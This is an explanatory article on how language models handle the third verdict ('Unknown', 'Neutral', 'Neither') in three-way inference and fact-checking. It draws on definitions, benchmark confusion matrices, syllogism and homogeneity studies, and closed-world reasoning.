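# Why language models collapse "cannot be determined" answers into true or false

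## What a "cannot be determined" answer says

The information that comes with a claim may show that the claim is true, show that it is false, or not settle the matter. The term "third verdict" here covers the last case, which has many other names, including "Unknown", "Neutral", "Uncertain", "not enough information" and "cannot be determined". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer "true" or "false" when the third verdict is correct. In some settings they make the opposite mistake and answer "Unknown" when the information does settle the claim. Both errors matter wherever people use a model to check a statement against a medical file, a contract or search results.

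A small example fixes the terms. Three premises describe a ferry that has just left port:

1. Everyone whose name is on the passenger list is aboard.
2. Ana's name is on the list.
3. Ben is not aboard.

The first two premises together make the hypothesis "Ana is aboard" true, and the last premise makes "Ben is aboard" false. Nothing in the premises bears on Carla, directly or by inference, so whether "Carla is aboard" is true cannot be determined.

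### The three-way definition

A set of premises S entails a hypothesis H, in symbols S ⊨ H, when H holds in every possible situation in which all the premises hold. With ¬H for the negation of H, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, define the labels as follows:

- True, if S ⊨ H
- False, if S ⊨ ¬H
- Unknown, if S entails neither H nor ¬H

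An "unknown" answer can therefore be proved. All three premises hold if Ana and Carla are both on the ferry, and they also hold if Ana is there alone. Carla is aboard in only the first situation. Such a pair of situations is enough to prove that the claim is underdetermined, meaning that the premises neither imply it nor rule it out.

The lack of a sentence on the subject is not enough to show that a claim cannot be determined. For example, take the hypothesis "Ben's name is on the list". No premise mentions Ben and the list together, so a hasty reader might answer Unknown. But if Ben's name were on the list, premise 1 would imply that he is aboard, which contradicts premise 3. The correct label is False, and the reader has produced a false unknown, which is an answer of Unknown to a claim that the premises settle.

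Likelihood plays no part in the definition. If Carla takes this ferry on 99 days out of 100, "Carla is aboard" is very probable but still Unknown, because the premises allow for a day when she isn't. The definition also requires premises that can all be true at once. If a fourth premise put Ben aboard, no possible situation would satisfy all the premises, so they would entail every hypothesis and its negation. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the premises are consistent. Under that assumption, negating a hypothesis swaps True and False and leaves Unknown unchanged, which gives researchers an easy check on a model's answers.

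A machine can check the labels in test sets built on this definition. *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) contains 487 sets of premises and 1,430 conclusions, which annotators wrote in both English and first-order logic, a formal language for "all", "some", "not", "and", "or" and "if". An inference engine then checked the labels. In one story, there are six kinds of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey that belongs to none of the first five. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True by elimination, "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False, and "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown because Joey does not appear in the premises. Where a conclusion depended on common sense that a writer had left out (for instance, that something located in a city is also located in that city's country), the team added it as a premise.

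An older research task, natural language inference, uses the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral, and applies them more loosely. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents the best-known dataset of this type, with about 570,000 sentence pairs. Paid workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answer for "might be true" was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". The workers could use their knowledge of the world, so the standard is what a sensible reader would conclude, which is weaker than requiring a conclusion to hold in every conceivable situation.

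This looseness shows up most in the neutral class. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether two sentences refer to the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they concern the same sinking, and are neutral if they concern two. Using captions of a single scene reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A model that misses a neutral label in such data may only be giving the answer that a minority of the annotators gave, which can't explain a miss on FOLIO or the ferry example.

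### Five meanings of the same words

The definition covers one meaning of "cannot be determined", that the information leaves the claim open. Carla's case is an example. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday one, in which a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The weight would settle the question, and any reader can see that it is missing.

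The same words can also mean that the speaker does not know. Suppose a harbour clerk who has not yet opened the passenger list is asked whether Ana is aboard and replies, "I can't tell." That is true of the clerk, even though the records establish that Ana is aboard. If the clerk had replied, "The records don't settle it", the answer would have been false, and anyone with the records could have refuted it. Refuting "I can't tell" takes evidence about what the clerk has read and worked out. Conversely, a clerk may feel quite sure that Carla is aboard while the records leave it open.

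A model's one-word "Unknown" could mean that the premises don't settle the question or that the model is uncertain. Huang and colleagues distinguish genuine underspecification from what they call epistemic Unknown, where the premises decide the case but the model returns the label out of uncertainty or instability. A benchmark with a three-way answer key grades only whether the answer is right about the evidence, so it marks "Unknown" wrong for "Ana is aboard" even if the model is uncertain.

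*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) defines true, false and neither by the knowledge a model has retained from training, rather than by premises. A statement is true for the model if that knowledge gives it a probability above some threshold, false if it gives the negation enough support, and neither if both fall short. The paper's test statements for "neither" use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The answer can also differ between models. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it belongs under "neither" for a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau.

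Research on abstention covers both meanings together. Kirichenko and colleagues count as an abstention any response that refrains from directly answering, whether it admits ignorance, adds caveats or points to what makes the question unanswerable. They still distinguish questions whose context lacks a detail, like the one about the dog, from questions with no agreed answer, which more detail from the asker would not settle.

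A sentence can be neither true nor false even when all the facts are known. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) give the example of five patients who take a drug, three of whom improve. Neither "The patients improved" nor "The patients didn't improve" is true, because three improved and two did not. On the account they adopt from formal semantics, a sentence of this form is true when every member of the group has the property, false when none has it, and without a truth value in between. "All the patients improved", by contrast, is false. Plural nouns are only one source of such truth-value gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* discusses "Mary has stopped smoking", said of a Mary who never smoked, and "John is old", said of a man of borderline age. More information would not make any of these sentences true or false. Nakshbandi and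 colleagues therefore chose the label "Neither" over "Unknown", but the models they tested still rarely recognised the gap.

Evidence can also conflict. Suppose Dan's name is on the passenger list, but the purser reports that he is not aboard. These premises contain too much information for the three-way definition, since they entail both "Dan is aboard" and its negation. In classical logic, such a contradiction also lets one derive unrelated statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logician Nuel Belnap's example of a computer that takes statements from several users. If one user enters that p is true and q is false, and another enters that p is false, a computer that reasons classically can derive that q is true. The logic that Belnap championed avoids this by using four values: true, false, neither and both.

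Test sets differ in how they label conflicting evidence. A prompt in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) defines "Uncertain" as too little information to prove or disprove the hypothesis, but also applies the label to conflicting conclusions. AVeriTeC, a fact-checking task discussed in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), has separate classes for "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". Separate classes help whoever acts on the answer decide whether to look for more evidence or work out which source to trust.

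Finally, "cannot be determined" may mean that none of the listed options is right. If the records show that Ana is on the car deck, and a model is asked whether she is on the upper or the lower deck, the correct response is to reject both options. Several abstention datasets contain multiple-choice questions of this type, with the correct answer removed. A model that replies "none of these" is claiming that every option is wrong. The information fully supports that claim, so "cannot be determined" in its ordinary meaning would be a mistake.

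Even the plain meaning, that the information leaves the claim open, covers both easy and hard cases. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, point out that makers of fact-checking benchmarks have to construct the evidence for their "not enough information" items, and how they do so determines what a system learns. A benchmark could pair the claim about Carla with a weather report, which has nothing to do with passengers, or with the list for yesterday's crossing, which names her but does not settle the claim. In their experiments, systems trained on items that allowed a shortcut failed to recognise evidence that was on topic but insufficient. A high score on the third label may therefore show only that a system can spot irrelevant text.

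### When a missing name means "not aboard"

Suppose someone now reads the whole passenger list and does not find Carla's name. Under Premise 1, everyone on the list is on the ferry, but the premise doesn't cover people who are not on the list. If passengers can also buy a ticket on deck without being added to the list, Carla may still be aboard and the answer remains "unknown". If the list includes everyone aboard, the answer is "not aboard".

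Reiter (1977) named these two readings in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Under the open-world assumption, a statement is unknown unless the record implies that it is true or false. Under the closed-world assumption, any positive statement that cannot be derived from the record counts as false. In Reiter's example, a user who finds no entry in an airline database for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect them. This convention makes the database much shorter, because the routes that a flight does not serve far outnumber those it does. But, as Reiter stressed, it presumes total knowledge of the domain.

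The closed-world rule can also contradict the premises. If the ferry example had the added premise "Carla or Dan is aboard", neither "Carla is aboard" nor "Dan is aboard" would follow from the premises, so the rule would make both false, which contradicts the added premise. Reiter proved that this never happens in a large class of databases, roughly those without such either-or statements.

Most real records are complete in some respects and not in others. For such cases, *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) describes a local closed-world assumption, which specifies the properties that the record covers completely. A claim that does not follow from the record counts as false if it concerns one of those properties, and as unknown otherwise. The table applies the three rules to the original ferry premises. In the last column, the record is complete about whose names are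 on the list but not about who is aboard.

| Hypothesis | Open world | Closed world | Complete only for names on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is aboard | True | True | True |
| Ben is aboard | False | False | False |
| Carla's name is on the list | Unknown | False | False |
| Carla is aboard | Unknown | False | Unknown |

Only the answers about Carla change, even though the facts about the ferry stay the same. A three-way question is therefore incomplete until the asker specifies how to treat claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, built two versions of their reasoning dataset, one for a closed world and one for an open world. In a closed world, every claim is True or False, and a claim that can't be proved is False. "Carla is aboard" would therefore be False, and "Carla is not aboard" would be True. An open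 world also allows Unknown, which would be the answer for both claims. A fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) states the open-world rule explicitly. The verdict "refuted" requires a positive statement in the evidence that contradicts the claim, and if the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict is always "insufficient". Belardinelli and colleagues likewise explain that "unknown" in their tests is a label implied by the stated rule, "not a general uncertainty score". Some of the models they tested answered "unknown" even when the prompt declared the record complete.

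### How a language model delivers a verdict

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Given the ferry premises, the hypothesis about Carla and a request to answer True, False or Unknown, it might assign 0.45 to "False", 0.35 to "Unknown", 0.15 to "True" and the rest to other tokens (the numbers are invented). Researchers can read the verdict directly from these probabilities by taking the most probable of the three labels, here "False". The 0.35 is the probability that the word "Unknown" comes next, not the probability that the premises leave Carla's whereabouts open, which they certainly do.

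More often the model writes an answer and a program searches it for the label. *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (2026) has the model write "T", "F" or "U" between a pair of output tags. Belardinelli and colleagues require an answer field in a fixed format and count anything unreadable as wrong. The label also depends on how the model picks its tokens. At temperature 0, it takes the most probable token at each step, so the invented distribution above would give "False" on practically every run. At temperature 1, the same model draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so about 35 runs in 100 would give the third verdict.

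A model can also write out its reasoning before the label. It computes each token from all the text before it, so the reasoning can shift the probabilities of the three labels. But the model can still write that nothing is known about Carla and then answer "False". A free-form reply may not contain a label. Kirichenko and colleagues used a second, smaller model to judge whether each reply was an abstention. The judge was correct on 88% of a hand-annotated sample, so abstention rates measured this way include its mistakes.

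The probabilities come from training, which typically runs in four stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example requests with good responses. Preference training uses people's judgments about which responses are better to make similar responses more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and rewards it when an automatic check finds the final answer correct. Each stage adjusts the same next-token probabilities, so each can make "Unknown" more or less likely after a given question. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly released series of models, published copies from successive stages after pretraining, and Kirichenko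 and colleagues used them to measure how each stage affects abstention.

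## How often models give the third label in three-way inference

A single accuracy score doesn't show how a model handles the third label, "Unknown". If a third of the claims in a test are underdetermined, a model that never answers "Unknown" can still score 67%. To see this failure, readers need a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model gave each answer for each correct label.

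### Too few third verdicts, or third verdicts in the wrong places

Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, published these counts for 16 models on FOLIO, the dataset whose labels an inference engine checked. Their main subject was whether models can translate formulas into English and back without changing the meaning, and FOLIO served as a comparison. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are history, but few papers print counts this complete. These are the results for GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time:

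| Correct label | Answered True | Answered False | Answered Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1,667 | 125 | 147 | 1,939 |
| False | 178 | 1,133 | 131 | 1,442 |
| Uncertain | 246 | 419 | 952 | 1,617 |

The bottom row shows that GPT-4o recognised 952 of the 1,617 underdetermined claims, a third-verdict recall of 59%. Its recall was 86% for true claims and 79% for false ones. Of the 665 underdetermined claims it missed, it called 419 false and 246 true.

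The "Answered Uncertain" column gives the precision, the share of "Uncertain" answers that were right. GPT-4o answered "Uncertain" 1,230 times and was right 952 times, or 77%. The other 278 were false unknowns.

The production ratio divides the number of third verdicts given by the number that are correct in the test set. For GPT-4o it is 1,230 / 1,617, or about 0.76. Two other ways of writing it are useful:

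production ratio = recall / precision = 1 + (false unknowns − misses) / underdetermined claims

The last form shows that false unknowns and misses cancel out, so a ratio of 1 can come from a perfect model or from one that makes both errors equally often. Karia and colleagues report precision and recall but no production ratios, so the ratios below are new calculations from their counts.

| Model | Third verdicts given | Correct among them | Recall | Precision | Production ratio |
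|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 310 | 111 | 8% | 36% | 0.21 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 767 | 434 | 27% | 57% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 1,230 | 952 | 59% | 77% | 0.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1,504 | 1,058 | 66% | 70% | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,611 | 691 | 43% | 43% | 1.00 |
| Granite-3.0-8B | 1,802 | 919 | 57% | 51% | 1.11 |

Mistral-7B answered "Uncertain" almost exactly as often as it should have, but most of those answers were wrong. It missed 912 underdetermined claims and labeled 920 true or false claims "Uncertain". Its recall on underdetermined claims was only 43%, when giving the same number of "Uncertain" answers at random would have reached 33%. GPT-4o answered "Uncertain" less often, on a quarter of all items, but found more of the underdetermined claims.

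Giving the third label too rarely and giving it to the wrong items are therefore different faults that need different fixes. A model like GPT-4o, which is mostly right when it gives the label but gives it too rarely, might improve with a prompt that made it answer "Uncertain" more often. The same prompt would probably do little for Mistral except replace missed unknowns with false ones. ChatGPT had both faults, and Granite gave the third label too often and was wrong about half the times it did.

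Of the 16 models, 11 had a ratio clearly below 1. All 16 had lower recall on uncertain claims than on true ones, and 13 had their lowest recall on "Uncertain". Each model gave up to about 5,000 answers, but FOLIO has only 1,430 conclusions, so many items must recur and small differences between models mean little.

The production ratio also depends on how the problem is written. Karia and colleagues ran the same test with the premises and conclusions in first-order logic instead of English. GPT-4o's recall barely changed, from 59% to 58%, but GPT-4o-mini's production ratio rose from 0.82 to 1.04, so it went from giving the third label slightly too rarely to slightly too often.

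### Syllogisms

FOLIO problems can take many steps to solve, but a syllogism has only two premises and a conclusion, each of the form "all", "no", "some" or "some ... not". Psychologists have studied for decades how people get syllogisms wrong. In *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2024) adapted a test designed for people into NeuBAROCO, a set of 790 problems in English and Japanese. The set contains 254 entailments, 188 contradictions and 348 neutral problems.

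On the English problems, GPT-4 correctly labelled 85% of the entailments, 94% of the contradictions and 50% of the neutral problems. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the neutral score to 62%, still 27 to 29 points below the scores for the other two labels. Without examples, GPT-3.5 scored 84% on entailments, 42% on contradictions and 29% on neutral problems. In Japanese, it correctly labelled only 3% of the neutral problems.

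One of the neutral problems has the premises "all B are A" and "all B are C" and the conclusion "all A are C". The conclusion does not follow, since all dogs are both animals and mammals, but not all animals are mammals. It would follow if the first premise were "all A are B", and people often read "all" sentences backwards in this way, which psychologists call a conversion error. Psychologists also describe an atmosphere effect, a preference for conclusions that resemble the premises in form. For example, "some canines are pets" and "some pets are smart" seem to imply "some canines are smart", but the smart pets might all be cats.

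Ozeki and colleagues tagged the problems that invite these errors and found that GPT-4 scored 41% on the conversion problems and 51% on the atmosphere problems, against 72% overall. They took this as a sign of human-like bias. However, they tagged only neutral problems, so the fairer comparison is with GPT-4's 50% on all neutral problems. It scored 9 points lower than that on conversion problems and about the same on atmosphere problems. In Japanese, with worked examples, GPT-4 did better on conversion problems (74%) than on neutral problems overall (64%). The two human errors may explain some of GPT-4's wrong answers, but it did about as badly on neutral problems that don't invite them.

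In an earlier psychological experiment, 440 participants averaged 53% on a multiple-choice version of the problems in Japanese, on which GPT-4 scored 95%. One of the five options was "none of them", but it was never the correct answer. The experiment therefore measured how well people find a valid conclusion, but not how well they recognise that the premises leave a conclusion open. Ozeki and colleagues note that researchers have no established method for comparing human and model accuracy on such problems.

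In a further test, the researchers asked GPT-4 to translate 90 English problems into logical notation before answering. It translated 87 correctly but answered only 75 correctly, so in at least 12 cases it translated the sentences correctly and then went wrong in working out what followed from them. A common mistake was to answer "contradiction" when the right answer was "neither".

### Everyday sentence pairs

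The gap can be even wider when a model judges from a picture. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) took 100 premises from Bowman and colleagues' dataset of photo captions. They used an image generator to draw each premise, then had GPT-4V or GPT-4o label three hypotheses about the picture. With one picture per premise, GPT-4V and GPT-4o were right on 90% and 86% of the entailments, 95% and 98% of the contradictions, and only 38% and 39% of the neutral pairs.

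The method makes this result likely. A picture of "two dogs are running through a field" has to show dogs of some breed, with or without a stick, so it fixes details that the sentence doesn't specify. Proving that the sentence leaves a hypothesis undetermined takes two situations that fit the sentence, one where the hypothesis is true and one where it is false, and a single picture shows only one situation.

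The researchers drew five pictures per premise and averaged GPT-4V's verdicts, counting entailment as 1, neutral as 0 and contradiction as −1. This raised its score on neutral pairs to 50%, while taking the majority verdict left it at 37%. GPT-4V labelled at least one picture neutral in only 48% of the neutral pairs, so averaging must have got some pairs right because entailment and contradiction verdicts cancelled out. In those cases GPT-4V gave a definite verdict on each picture, and the disagreement between verdicts showed that the premise did not determine the answer.

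Small models trained specifically for this task show a milder version of the gap. The main model in *Tree Matching Networks for Natural Language Inference* (2025) recognised 65% of neutral pairs, 79% of entailments and 81% of contradictions. Its precision on neutral was also 65%, which gives a production ratio of almost exactly 1. Like Mistral on FOLIO, it gave about the right number of third verdicts but often gave them to the wrong pairs. A baseline model in the same paper labelled all 9,960 test pairs as entailments, so it scored 35% and recognised no neutral pairs.

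Large models can also lean towards entailment. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *VakyArth*, tested models including Gemma-4-31B and Command-A on Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam items written by native speakers. Many of the items turn on figures of speech. In one, a teacher tells Rahul that he has conquered a fort by passing an exam, and a reader who took this literally would conclude that he had won a real fort. Pooled across models, 79% of answers to entailment items were correct. For contradictions, the models accepted the literal reading by answering "entailment" 54% of the time, and answered "contradiction" and "neutral" 23% of the time each. Singh and colleagues do not report recall for neutral items, so their result shows a pull towards "entailment" but not how many neutral answers the models missed because of it.

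Neutral is not always the hardest label. In *XNLIeu* (Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2024), the ranking of the labels depended partly on how people had written the test. The team trained a model on Basque translations of English sentence pairs and scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. On translated test pairs, neutral scored lowest at 81, against 83 for entailment and 88 for contradiction. Basque speakers then wrote new pairs, avoiding the word cues that often give away a label. On these, entailment scored lowest at 71, against 74 for neutral and 80 for contradiction.

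Models can also give the third label too often. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) used models with 4 billion parameters to judge whether steps in mathematical reasoning followed from known facts, contradicted them, or were "neutral", with GPT-4.1's labels as the standard. Most of the models' errors were "neutral" labels on steps that GPT-4.1 had put in one of the other two classes.

### Fact-checking with a "not enough evidence" class

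In fact-checking, the premises are passages that someone has to find, and they may be incomplete or contradict each other. *AVeriTeC* (2023) pairs real-world claims with web evidence written as questions and answers. Its four labels are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports that no system scored above 0.1 on either of the last two classes in the second public competition on this dataset. But the systems also had to search for their evidence, so it is unclear from the scores whether the search or the verdict failed.

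In November 2026 two studies from the same research group separated these steps. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave four models the same evidence for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each packet mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims. The sample contained 105 supported claims, 105 refuted ones, 45 with not enough evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence. The table shows precision and production ratios calculated from the published results.

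| Judge | "Not enough information" answers | Correct among them | Recall | Precision | Production ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 93 | 33 | 73% | 35% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 139 | 36 | 80% | 26% | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 151 | 38 | 84% | 25% | 3.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 218 | 42 | 93% | 19% | 4.8 |

All four models answered "not enough information" far too often. Nemotron had the highest recall for this verdict, but it gave a definite verdict on only 79 of the 300 claims and was right on 99 overall. The smallest model had the lowest recall but the most correct answers, 186. Even if the 45 conflicting claims are counted as "not enough information", at most 90 claims called for that answer, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gave it 151 times.

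The models almost never recognised conflicting evidence. The smallest Qwen model identified 7 of the 45 cases, and the others identified one or none. A benchmark that merged the two classes would hide this difference.

Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the annotators' evidence and left only the passages about other claims. They tested two single models and two procedures that split the work into several roles. Each of the four still gave a definite verdict on between 7% and 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been sound, since a model can learn the answer in training and a stray passage can happen to bear on the claim. In the large majority of cases, however, the models correctly identified the lack of relevant evidence.

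Their other study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, shows that this ability depends heavily on the evidence being plainly off-topic. It tested claims from FEVER, a Wikipedia-based dataset, and its harder successor FEVER 2.0, first against a few dozen selected sentences and then against all of Wikipedia. Both settings used the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Of the 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information", the system got 49 right with the small collections and 14 right with all of Wikipedia, so recall fell from 75% to 22%. Of the 51 errors in the second setting, 48 were definite verdicts and three were technical failures.

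For 39 of the 65 claims, the small collections had contained nothing on the subject. Wikipedia supplied pages on the subject that did not settle the claim, but the model treated them as if they did. Qiu and colleagues warned about this difference between absent and insufficient evidence. Some of the definite verdicts could still be right, because annotators can overlook a relevant sentence in Wikipedia. The production ratio in this setting was at most 0.63, even if every other error on the Wikipedia claims was a false unknown. On AVeriTeC claims with the annotators' evidence, the same system answered "not enough information" 30 times, and six of those answers were right. Only seven claims carried that label, so the ratio was 4.3.

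A fact-checking system can give the third label even when its model chose another. The Czech team's system checked each reply against a set of rules and changed any definite verdict that broke them to "not enough information". With the small collections, 33 claims ended as false unknowns even though the model had received all the annotated evidence. The model had abstained on 15 of them, and the system had replaced a definite verdict on the other 18. In one case, the model correctly wrote that the evidence refuted the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. Because the verdict didn't match the reasoning, the system changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

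To test whether this behaviour was specific to one model, the team gave the same evidence to ten models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Each model ended up with the third label on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The models themselves produced 391 of these 476 abstentions, and the rules produced the rest. Some of the abstentions may have been justified, because the team had not checked whether the models were given all the necessary evidence.

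Results differ again for scientific claims. The three language models tested in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) did well on "not enough evidence", with F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85. They did worse on "contradict", where two of the three scored 0.51 and 0.31. A smaller model built for natural language inference correctly labelled only 5% of the claims that lacked enough evidence. Its recall and precision on contradictions imply that it labelled about 45% of all claims as contradicted, when only 7.5% were. Using such a model for fact-checking would therefore produce many false refutations.

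How often a model gives the third label also depends on the procedure it follows. In *MiniVer-V*, Chen, Kong and Cai (2026) tested claims about 195 short videos, 59 of which lacked enough evidence for a verdict. Their system, running on Claude Sonnet 4, added evidence until it judged that it had enough. If the candidate evidence ran out first, one version had to give a verdict and another answered "insufficient." The second version nearly doubled recall on the insufficient cases. Both versions used the same model, so at least part of the low recall came from requiring a verdict.

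Except for *MiniVer-V*, these 2026 results come from open models, many of them small enough to run on one machine. The error rates may not apply to the strongest systems of that year.

### How much of the gap could human disagreement explain?

The correct labels come from people in most of these tests, and people agree least on neutral. The kappa values from Bowman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap this could explain. When a label makes up a share p of all judgments and has kappa κ, the probability that a second annotator gives that label, once a first annotator has given it, is

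p + κ(1 − p)

The three labels are about equally common in their data, so p is one third. The formula gives 73% for neutral, where kappa is 0.60, compared with 81% for entailment and 85% for contradiction. A second person would therefore score about 8 to 11 points lower on neutral than on the other labels.

The picture-based test by Ignatev and colleagues used pairs from the same dataset, and its scores were 47 to 59 points lower for neutral than for the other two labels. Human disagreement of this size could account for no more than about a fifth of that gap. But it could explain more than half of the 14-to-16-point gap in *Tree Matching Networks for Natural Language Inference*, if people disagreed about that paper's test pairs as much as they did about Bowman and colleagues' captions.

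People can reasonably disagree about a sentence pair even when its original labels were unanimous. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people relabeled 122 sentence pairs and explained their choices. The researchers had included 12 pairs with unanimous original labels, four for each label, to check that participants were paying attention. Participants gave different labels to those pairs too, with reasonable explanations. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that disagreement affects all three labels, not just neutral.

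*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted annotators' explanations by type and compared how often their labels matched. When the explanation was that the text does not mention something, the labels matched in 90% of cases in one dataset and 88% in another. For explanations based on word meaning, implied meaning or background knowledge, agreement ranged from 73% to 81%. Human disagreement therefore doesn't easily explain a model's errors on pairs that are neutral because the text does not mention something.

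Logic fixes the answers in FOLIO and the syllogisms, but their English premises may still be open to interpretation. Even when Karia and colleagues wrote the FOLIO problems in logical notation, which leaves almost nothing to interpret, GPT-4o's recall was 25 points lower for uncertain claims than for true ones.

Fact-checking labels raise a different problem, because annotators and models may apply different standards of proof. One FEVER claim says that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film. The evidence describes it as science fiction, and the annotators marked the claim as refuted. The model in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* answered "not enough information", which the benchmark scored as an error. But a film can be both science fiction and horror, so the model was right under the strict three-way definition. The team read the 15 claims on which the model itself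 had abstained despite complete evidence, and tentatively concluded that it had applied a stricter standard than the annotators in all of them. At least some of the "not enough information" answers scored as errors in fact-checking may therefore be disputes about the label. Definite verdicts on claims that Wikipedia leaves open are harder to explain this way, since a stricter standard of proof would have produced fewer of them.

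## Treating "not shown to be true" as false

When GPT-4o misclassified an underdetermined claim in FOLIO, it labeled the claim false more often than true. It may have wrongly treated the claim as false because nothing showed it to be true. People often reason this way and are often right. For example, someone who reads a whole menu without finding soup concludes that the restaurant doesn't serve it.

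Inferring "false" from "not shown to be true" takes two steps, and each needs an assumption. Going from "not shown to be true" to "not true" requires a complete record, such as a passenger list that names everyone on the ferry. Going from "not true" to "false" requires that every sentence be either true or false, a principle called bivalence. Bivalence holds for "Carla is aboard", since she either is or isn't, whatever the records contain. It arguably fails for "The patients improved" when only three of the five patients improved.

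In the notation of the three-way definition, the faulty inference goes from S ⊭ H (the premises do not entail H) to S ⊨ ¬H (the premises entail its negation). Applying it to positive and negative statements alike leads to a contradiction. The ferry premises entail neither "Carla is aboard" nor "Carla is not aboard", so both would be false, and Carla would be neither on the ferry nor off it. The closed-world assumption avoids this by applying only to positive statements.

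Without bivalence, a sentence that is not true isn't necessarily false. In strong Kleene logic, a three-valued logic that Ripley (2011) describes, a true sentence has the value 1, a false one has 0, and a sentence that is neither has 0.5. Negation turns a value v into 1 − v, so the negation of a false sentence is true, but the negation of a sentence at 0.5 is also at 0.5. Someone who learns only that a sentence is not true therefore can't tell whether its negation is true or is also neither true nor false.

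### When three of five patients improved

In October 2026, Nakshbandi and colleagues tested whether models infer "false" from "not true" when they have all the facts. Their dataset, HomogeneityNLI, is named after what linguists call homogeneity, which means that a sentence about "the patients" is clearly true or false only if the patients are all alike in the relevant respect.

The dataset has 100 scenarios with ten items each. In one scenario, a card shows five hearts. Depending on the item, the premise adds that three are red and two are not, that all are red, or that none are. The hypothesis is "The hearts were red", "The hearts weren't red", or a version with "all", "not all" or "some". Items from the same scenario differ in only a few words, so those words must cause any change in a model's answer. When three hearts are red and two are not, the correct label is "Neither" for "The hearts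 were red" and "The hearts weren't red", False for "All the hearts were red", and True for "Not all the hearts were red".

The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to larger or newer models. The basic prompt told the model to answer "Neither" if the premise made the hypothesis neither clearly true nor clearly false. These are the answers for mixed groups, averaged over the seven models:

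| Hypothesis | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hearts were red | 13% | 47% | 40% |
| The hearts weren't red | 8% | 84% | 8% |

On average, the models judged both sentences "Neither" in only 5% of scenarios, and the best model, Gemma 2, did so in 15%. But the models made only 23 mistakes in 5,600 answers to the other eight types of item. Those types include the sentences with "all" and "not all" about the same mixed groups, so the models could evidently count the hearts and handle negation.

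Across the whole dataset, the models answered "Neither" about a quarter as often as they should have (a production ratio of about 0.25). They gave that answer in 24% of the cases where it was correct (recall), and at least 94% of their "Neither" answers were right (precision).

Four of the seven models most often answered "False" to both plain sentences. A sentence and its negation can't both be false in two-valued logic, so these models were not simply applying it. They seem to have treated "The hearts were red" as true only if all of them were red and "The hearts weren't red" as true only if none were, and to have answered "False" otherwise.

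The models' written reasoning supports this. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, 457 of the 497 explanations (92%) for answering "False" to the positive sentence restated it as a claim about every member of the group. One explanation reads "The hypothesis claims that all cows are in the barn" and then points out that one cow isn't. For the negated sentence, 48% of the explanations for "False" restated it as a claim that no member had the property. Nakshbandi and colleagues conclude that the models correctly identify when each sentence is true and then treat every other case as false.

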